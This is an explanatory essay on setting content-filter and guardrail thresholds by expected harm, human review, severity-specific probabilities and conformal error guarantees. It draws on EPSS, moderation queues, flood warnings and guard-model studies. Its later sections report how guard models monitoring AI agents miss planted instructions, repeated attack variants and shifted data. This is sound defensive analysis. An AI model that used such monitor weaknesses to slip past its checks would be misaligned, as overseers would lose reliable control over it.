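Version 5 of EPSS appeared on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scores 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1. The company also refined the model's calibration, which matters to teams that multiply its probabilities by expected losses. The announcement includes no new figures for effort, coverage or efficiency.

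A new version of a scoring system can change the effect of an existing threshold. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the same threshold led to a different amount of work after the change from version 3 to version 4. An organisation that kept its old threshold would have unintentionally changed its patching policy. Operators of content filters face the same problem whenever a vendor updates the classifier.

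Outsiders also have trouble checking the model. In 2022, a CERT/CC employee in the EPSS interest group complained that even members couldn't see important details of how it made predictions, and that donors could stop supplying the data at any time. Empirical Security has since promised long-term support, which makes losing the data a less pressing risk but leaves users dependent on one company.

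### Probability without impact

EPSS has the opposite fault to a severity cut-off because it estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw but not how much damage they would do. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw on a company's test server, which would cost the company $1,000, and a 1% chance of exploiting one in its payment system, which would cost $5 million. The expected losses are $200 and $50,000. If the company patched only flaws with a probability of at least 10%, it would fix the test server and leave the payment system alone. Google's filters, which use only probability, can lead to the same kind of mistake.

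EPSS predicts whether anyone will exploit a flaw anywhere, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that a particular company has a 20% chance of an attack through that flaw. Similarly, the probability that a message violates policy differs from the probability that someone will act on the message.

A security team can at least estimate what an attack on its own systems would cost, and it can check predictions of exploitation against later attacks. A content filter's operator seldom has either piece of information. Mistakes also have different consequences. An unnecessary patch mainly wastes the team's time, and a team that postpones a patch can still apply it next week, but a filter's operator can't take back a dangerous answer once someone has read it.

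Spring and colleagues proposed replacing scores with decision trees that take ratings in words and lead directly to one of four actions: defer the fix, include it in scheduled maintenance, do it sooner than usual, or drop everything else to do it. Organisations that write patches and those that apply them get separate trees. The team argued that numbers are more useful when data are available and people agree on how to measure, and that neither was true of software flaws. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* still makes this argument. The argument is less convincing for likelihood now that Empirical Security collects evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, but it is still fair for impact.

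A decision tree avoids arithmetic on ordinal ratings because its designer chooses an action for each combination of ratings. A content filter could work this way, for example by sending possible attack plans to a reviewer even at low probability and directing people in crisis to support. The designer still has to judge when waiting would do more harm than acting. Spring and colleagues called their trees a hypothesis that others should test.

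## Setting thresholds by expected harm or a guaranteed error rate

The expected-loss rule weights each severity level's net loss by its probability. An operator who uses it instead of a severity cut-off therefore needs a classifier that gives a probability for every level, not just the most likely one. The rule works best if the net losses, or harm weights, stay outside the classifier, so that two operators can apply different weights to the same probabilities. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a family of guard models, similarly separates what a text implies from what a company wants its product to block, so the company can change its blocking policy without retraining the model.

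### Exposure

A harmful post does more damage if a million people see it than if ten do. Social media platforms already allow for this when they choose which posts to review first. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, describe the usual arrangement. AI models remove posts that clearly break the rules and send uncertain ones to human reviewers, of whom companies such as Meta and TikTok employ tens of thousands. Platforms order the reviewers' queue by one of three quantities:

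- the violation probability
- the violation probability multiplied by the post's recent views
- the violation probability multiplied by the views the post is likely to get from now on

Suppose one post has a 10% chance of being a violation and 50,000 expected views, and another has a 90% chance and 1,000 expected views. The expected numbers of violating views are 5,000 and 900. A platform that orders its queue by probability alone would review the second post first, although the first has greater expected harm if both violations are equally bad.

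Counting expected views can still waste reviewers' time on posts that never become popular. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, one text post and one video arrive each period, and reviewers can check only one item per period. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm a period for five periods, or 10 in all. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, and the other half do 6 units a period for four periods. A new video's expected harm is therefore 15 units, so both rules that count views put it ahead of the text. Waiting one period and reviewing the video only if it takes off lowers the average harm from 10 units a period to 8.

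The team's practical version of this idea caps the number of future views that count towards a post's priority. They tested it in simulations that combined the real view histories of YouTube videos with synthetic violation probabilities. The capped version reduced violating views by at least 3.6% compared with the existing rules and needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number of violating views.

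None of these rules includes severity, so a view of a mild insult counts as much as a view of bomb-making instructions. Adding a severity weight would be simple. If each view of the second post in the example did 100 times as much harm as a view of the first, the second post's score would rise from 900 to 90,000 and it would move to the front of the queue.

Exposure matters less for blocking than for ordering a queue. If the harm of a bad post and the value of a good one grow in proportion to the audience, doubling the audience doubles both and leaves the decision unchanged. Exposure changes the decision only when some consequences don't grow with the audience, such as the time a reviewer spends or the annoyance of an author whose post is blocked.

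### Human review as a third action

Suppose a miss costs M, a false block costs F, and a human review costs r and always gives the right answer. For an item with violation probability p, the expected cost is pM if the filter allows it, (1 − p)F if the filter blocks it, and r if a person reviews it. Review is the best choice when

r/M < p < 1 − r/F

If the operator assigns a loss of 9 to a miss, 1 to a false block and 0.3 to a review, people should review items with a probability of harm between about 3% and 70%. Without reviewers, the operator would block everything above 10%. If the loss assigned to a review were more than 0.9, review would never be worthwhile.

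Review is most valuable when allowing and blocking an item are both risky. With the earlier weights, item A (97% low, 3% high) has an expected loss of 30 units if the filter allows it and 4.85 if the filter blocks it. Blocking has the lower expected loss, so a perfect review is worth up to 4.85 units. Item B is certain to be medium, so reviewing it is worth nothing.

Reviewers' mistakes can cancel much of this benefit. If reviewers missed one in ten high-severity messages, reviewing item A would have an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.1 × 1000 = 3 units, and the review would be worth at most 1.85 units. Delay is also a problem, since people may see a post while it waits in the queue, and a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds.

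*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek et al., 2022) describes two ways to divide moderation between a model and human reviewers. For posts that users have reported, the model removes those that are almost certainly harmful, and people review the rest. New posts are too numerous for people to review that many, so the model approves those that are almost certainly harmless and leaves the others to people. The team sets thresholds to automate as many decisions as possible at a chosen precision, such as that of human moderators. They tune a separate threshold for each thing the model detects, such as weapons or rude gestures, because a score of 0.42 might be high enough for one and too low for another. Because precision counts every error equally, this method would also need severity weights to minimise harm.

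### Uncertain harm weights

One objection to using expected harm is that someone has to make up the weights. *AI Harmonics* argues that the distances between different kinds of harm may not be measurable. Its method ranks categories of AI harm by whom they affect, using nine groups of people that the user puts in order of severity. With an illustrative order, political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

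This method still has the problem of distances because it spaces the groups equally. Its score is the average rank of the affected groups, minus 0.5, divided by nine. A category that affects only the fifth group scores 0.5, and so does one that affects the first and ninth groups equally often. Any other spacing could break that tie. The scores also depend on the order of the groups. Up to five random swaps barely changed the ranking of categories, but a complete reordering could move the score for political and economic harm to anywhere between 0.13 and 0.86.

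*AI Harmonics* sets priorities but not a blocking threshold. An operator who chooses a threshold uses weights even without stating them, because allowing an item like A implies an upper limit on the weight for high severity.

Nor does the operator need an exact weight. A sensitivity test finds the weight at which the decision changes and checks whether the plausible values all lie on one side of it. If an item has a probability p of being high severity and is otherwise low, with a net loss of −5, the decision changes at

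5(1 − p)/p

For item A, this is 0.97 × 5/0.03, or about 162. Anyone who thinks allowing a high-severity item is more than about 32 times as bad as blocking a low-severity one should block item A. Suppose an operator can only place the high-severity weight between 500 and 5,000.

| Chance of high severity | Weight at which the decision changes | Decision for weights from 500 to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
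| 3% | 162 | block |
| 1% | 495 | block |
| 0.3% | 1,662 | depends on the weight |
| 0.05% | 9,995 | allow |

If the weight is uncertain by a factor of ten, the decision is unclear only for items with chances between about 0.1% and 1%, which the operator could send to reviewers. The test also answers part of the argument in *AI Harmonics*, because it compares each kind of harm with the loss from blocking. An operator can often do this without deciding exactly how psychological harm compares with financial harm. But someone still has to weigh the two kinds against each other when reviewers have time for only some of the items.

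This reply fails when the range of plausible weights is too wide. For help with a mass-casualty attack, the weights might run from a thousand to a million. Whether to block would then be unsettled whenever the chance of such help is between about 0.0005% and 0.5%, which could include a large share of ordinary chemistry questions.

It also depends on the probabilities, and those of 1% or less are the hardest to check. The loss from blocking is also uncertain. At the crisis-support service in the earlier example, where wrongly blocking a low-severity message loses 40 units, the decision on item A changes at a weight of about 1,293. If people disagree about whether blocking a message from someone in danger does good or harm, varying the size of the weight won't settle whether it should be positive or negative.

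### A guaranteed error rate

An operator who can't settle on weights can set a limit on errors instead. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next item at or below a target, α, even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate.

The operator first collects n labelled items and defines a loss, such as 1 for a harmful item that gets through and 0 otherwise. B is the largest loss that any item can cause. For each possible threshold, the operator works out the average loss on the labelled items, and then picks the most permissive threshold for which

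n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term accounts for the next item, whose loss is still unknown, by assigning it the maximum possible loss. If the average over all n + 1 items stays within the target under that assumption, it will do so whatever the next item's actual loss is. The proof then relies on the items being exchangeable, meaning the new item is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss can't exceed their average. The loss must also have an upper limit and must never rise as the filter gets stricter.

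With 499 labelled items, a largest loss of 1 and a target of 2%, the condition becomes (losses + 1)/500 ≤ 0.02, so the threshold may let through at most nine harmful items. With fewer than 49 labelled items, the condition would fail even if the threshold let through no harmful items, and the method would fall back on the strictest setting.

The formula also gives a guarantee for the "pessimistic" threshold in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. That threshold misses none of the 100 known harmful items used to set it, so its expected miss rate on new harmful items of the same kind is at most 1/101, or about 1%.

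If the error rate is computed over all messages and 1% of them are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing has a 1% error rate and meets a 2% target. To guarantee that a filter catches 98% of harmful messages, the operator must calibrate it on harmful messages alone.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

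The method is least useful for rare, extreme harm. If loss is measured in units of harm and the worst item has a loss of 1000, then with 499 labelled items the second term alone is 1000/500 = 2 units, 100 times a target of 0.02. Meeting that target would take at least 49,999 labelled items, all with zero loss. If the top severity level has no upper limit, B has no finite value and the formula can't be used. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid version of the method, but it still assumes exchangeable data.

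The basic method can't include the loss from wrongly blocking a message, because that loss rises as the filter gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such a loss the method can fail by almost any amount. One repair is to replace each message's loss with the worst loss it would have at any stricter threshold. For a harmless message, this counts the loss from blocking it even when the filter lets it through, so the repair is of little use here. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise and fall.

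### Guaranteed error rates in practice

*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal methods to bound the risk of unsafe text. An ordinary guard model checks each claim as a chatbot writes it. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate a phone. A guard model scores every tap, swipe or typed entry the agent proposes. The system carries out steps that score at or below the threshold and passes the rest to another model, which can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort.

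With 1,075 labelled steps and a target of 5%, the method set a threshold of 0.952. The system carried out 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and carried out. This is well within the target, but the paper gives 1,075 as the size of both the calibration pool and the holdout set, so the test may not be independent.

Feng and colleagues say the chosen threshold is better than any of the fixed ones they tried, because it lets the agent do more while staying within the target. It looks less favourable in terms of expected harm when compared with a fixed threshold of 0.9, at which the system carried out 89.02% of steps, and 1.86% of all steps were harmful and carried out. Moving to 0.952 therefore let the system carry out ten more steps, six of them harmful. Allowing those ten makes sense only if a harmful step is less than two-thirds as bad as interrupting a safe one,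 which is hard to believe of unintended money transfers. Conformal risk control picks the most permissive threshold within the target, whether or not the extra items are worth allowing.

The team also tested CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks. Harmful steps that CORA executed made up 4.37% of all steps, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent running without CORA. But CORA executed 79.8% of steps, while AutoGLM executed only 44.4%. Of the steps each executed, 5.3% were harmful for CORA and 6.4% for AutoGLM. The loss is also binary, so sharing a contact list by mistake counts as much as emptying a bank account.

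Operators of commercial filters often have no score to calibrate, because the filter reports only a flag or a coarse severity level. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) control errors without a score in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. They use a general-purpose language model that answers "block" or "allow" and choose its instructions instead of a threshold.

In their simpler method, software writes 20 versions of the instructions. The team counts how many attacks each version misses on held-out examples and calculates an upper limit for its true miss rate, adjusted for having tried 20 versions. Among the versions whose upper limit is within the target, they choose the one that lets through the largest number of harmless items. This procedure keeps the miss rate within the target with a probability of at least 90%, whereas conformal risk control limits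 the average miss rate. A more elaborate method rewrites the instructions step by step, using restricted feedback from the held-out examples.

The team tried targets of 10%, 20% and 30% for detecting planted instructions and similar attacks. Every certified version stayed within its target on fresh test data. In 4 of 12 settings, the simpler method produced no version that could be certified, while the step-by-step method produced one in all 12. Stricter targets could also block more harmless items. On one dataset with GPT-4o mini, the step-by-step method let through 86% of harmless items at the 30% target but 58% at the 10% target.

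Even a 10% miss rate would be far too high for attack plans. To certify a 1% miss rate with the simpler method, the team would need at least 528 held-out attacks and a version that missed none of them. For 0.1%, they would need about 5,300.

All these guarantees assume that future data resemble the calibration data. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations in one collection but 46% of the planted instructions in another, although it wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless items in both (9% and 10%). A guaranteed miss rate based on the first collection would not have held for the second.

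Feng and colleagues suggest reweighting the calibration data to match how often people use each app. That would help if users switched from maps to banking, but not if attackers found a new trick within the banking app. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate their certificates. They also simulated an attacker who could try up to 100 variants of each attack. Instructions certified for a 10% target missed at most 7%, while two sets of instructions written without a risk limit reached 80%. This result is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

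### A probability threshold for each severity level

Weather services face a related problem when they issue yellow, orange or red warnings from uncertain forecasts. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, keep the severity levels but give each its own probability threshold. They illustrate the method with an imaginary river town.

| River height | Consequence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Probability threshold | Warning |
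|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 metres | flooded causeway, detours | 1 | 50% | yellow |
| Above 4 metres | closed primary school | 3 | 25% | orange |
| Above 6 metres | a third of the town cut off | 4 | 20% | red |

The cost ratios come from consulting residents, and each threshold is calculated from its ratio with the same formula as a filter's two-outcome threshold. The service issues the highest warning whose threshold the forecast reaches.

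The levels are nested, so "above 3 metres" includes every worse flood. Taggart and Wilke give the example of a service that warns at a probability of 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. If the levels were separate, only the second forecast would trigger a warning, although the first gives a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. With nested levels, both do. The framework also requires that a higher probability or severity never lowers the warning, and that the lowest row and column of the matrix never trigger one. Cox similarly requires that the lowest row and column be green.

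A content filter could use the same design. Using the thresholds worked out earlier for otherwise safe items, it would block an item if the chance of medium severity or worse reached 33% or the chance of high severity reached about 1%. For items that are otherwise low in severity, the same weights give thresholds of 20% and about 0.5%. Either way, the filter would block item B and also item A, which an ordinary cut-off at medium let through.

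The rule can still differ from expected harm, because it considers each level separately. Suppose the chances of reaching the three levels in the flood example are 45%, 24% and 19%. Each is just below its threshold, so there is no warning. Now suppose a filter had the same thresholds and only one action, with net losses of −1, 1, 3 and 4 for the four possible outcomes. The expected net loss from allowing the item would be

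0.55 × (−1) + 0.21 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.19 × 4 = 0.57

This is positive, so the filter should block the item, but the separate thresholds would let it through. When losses rise in this way, the rule can err only by allowing too much. The problem is smaller for a weather service because each warning leads to a different action, such as putting up detour signs, closing a school or evacuating homes. A filter that could offer support, hold a message for review or block it would fit the framework better than one that can only block or allow.

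Taggart and Wilke also provide a scoring rule that matches the thresholds. At a threshold of t, the rule assigns a penalty of t points for a false alarm, 1 − t for a miss, and zero for a correct forecast. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is (1 − q)t for going above the threshold and q(1 − t) for staying below it. The penalty for going above is smaller exactly when q is greater than t, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

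The service then weights each threshold by its importance, using weights of 1, 3 and 10 in the flood example. Suppose the river reaches 5 metres. A forecaster who gave no warning missed two levels and scores 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.75. One who gave a red warning was wrong only about the top level and scores 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is better because it is lower. These weights affect how the service compares forecasters but not which warning it should issue. Taggart and Wilke recommend fixing them before any evaluation, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular system.

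In a simulation of a million days of heat forecasts, the scoring rule ranked imaginary forecasters as intended, with lower scores being better. A well-informed forecaster averaged 0.0333 with the correct thresholds, 0.0350 with thresholds that were too low, and 0.0352 with thresholds that were too high. A forecaster with poorer information and the correct thresholds averaged 0.0984. In this example, the quality of information affected the score far more than errors in the thresholds did, but the wrong thresholds were only 5 to 10 percentage points off.

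Taggart and Wilke also applied the framework to rain from a cyclone that hit Queensland in December 2023. One forecast came from a single run of a weather model, so it could only give each level a probability of 0% or 100%. On the day itself, it scored worse than never warning under four of the five sets of weights, while an ensemble from the same forecasting centre did substantially better than never warning. This was only one storm, and the single run also put the heaviest rain in the wrong place. But a filter that reports only its most likely severity level has the same limitation, since the operator can only treat that level as certain.

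To use the framework, an operator would need a filter that outputs the probability of an item reaching each severity level, with probabilities that are accurate near thresholds as low as 1%. The levels would have to be defined clearly enough for reviewers to agree afterwards on which one an item had reached. A weather service can read a rain gauge, but a filter's operator would have to pay people to label a sample of both blocked and allowed items. At a 1% threshold, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, so the labels on a handful of rare, high-severity items could determine which of two classifiers scores better.
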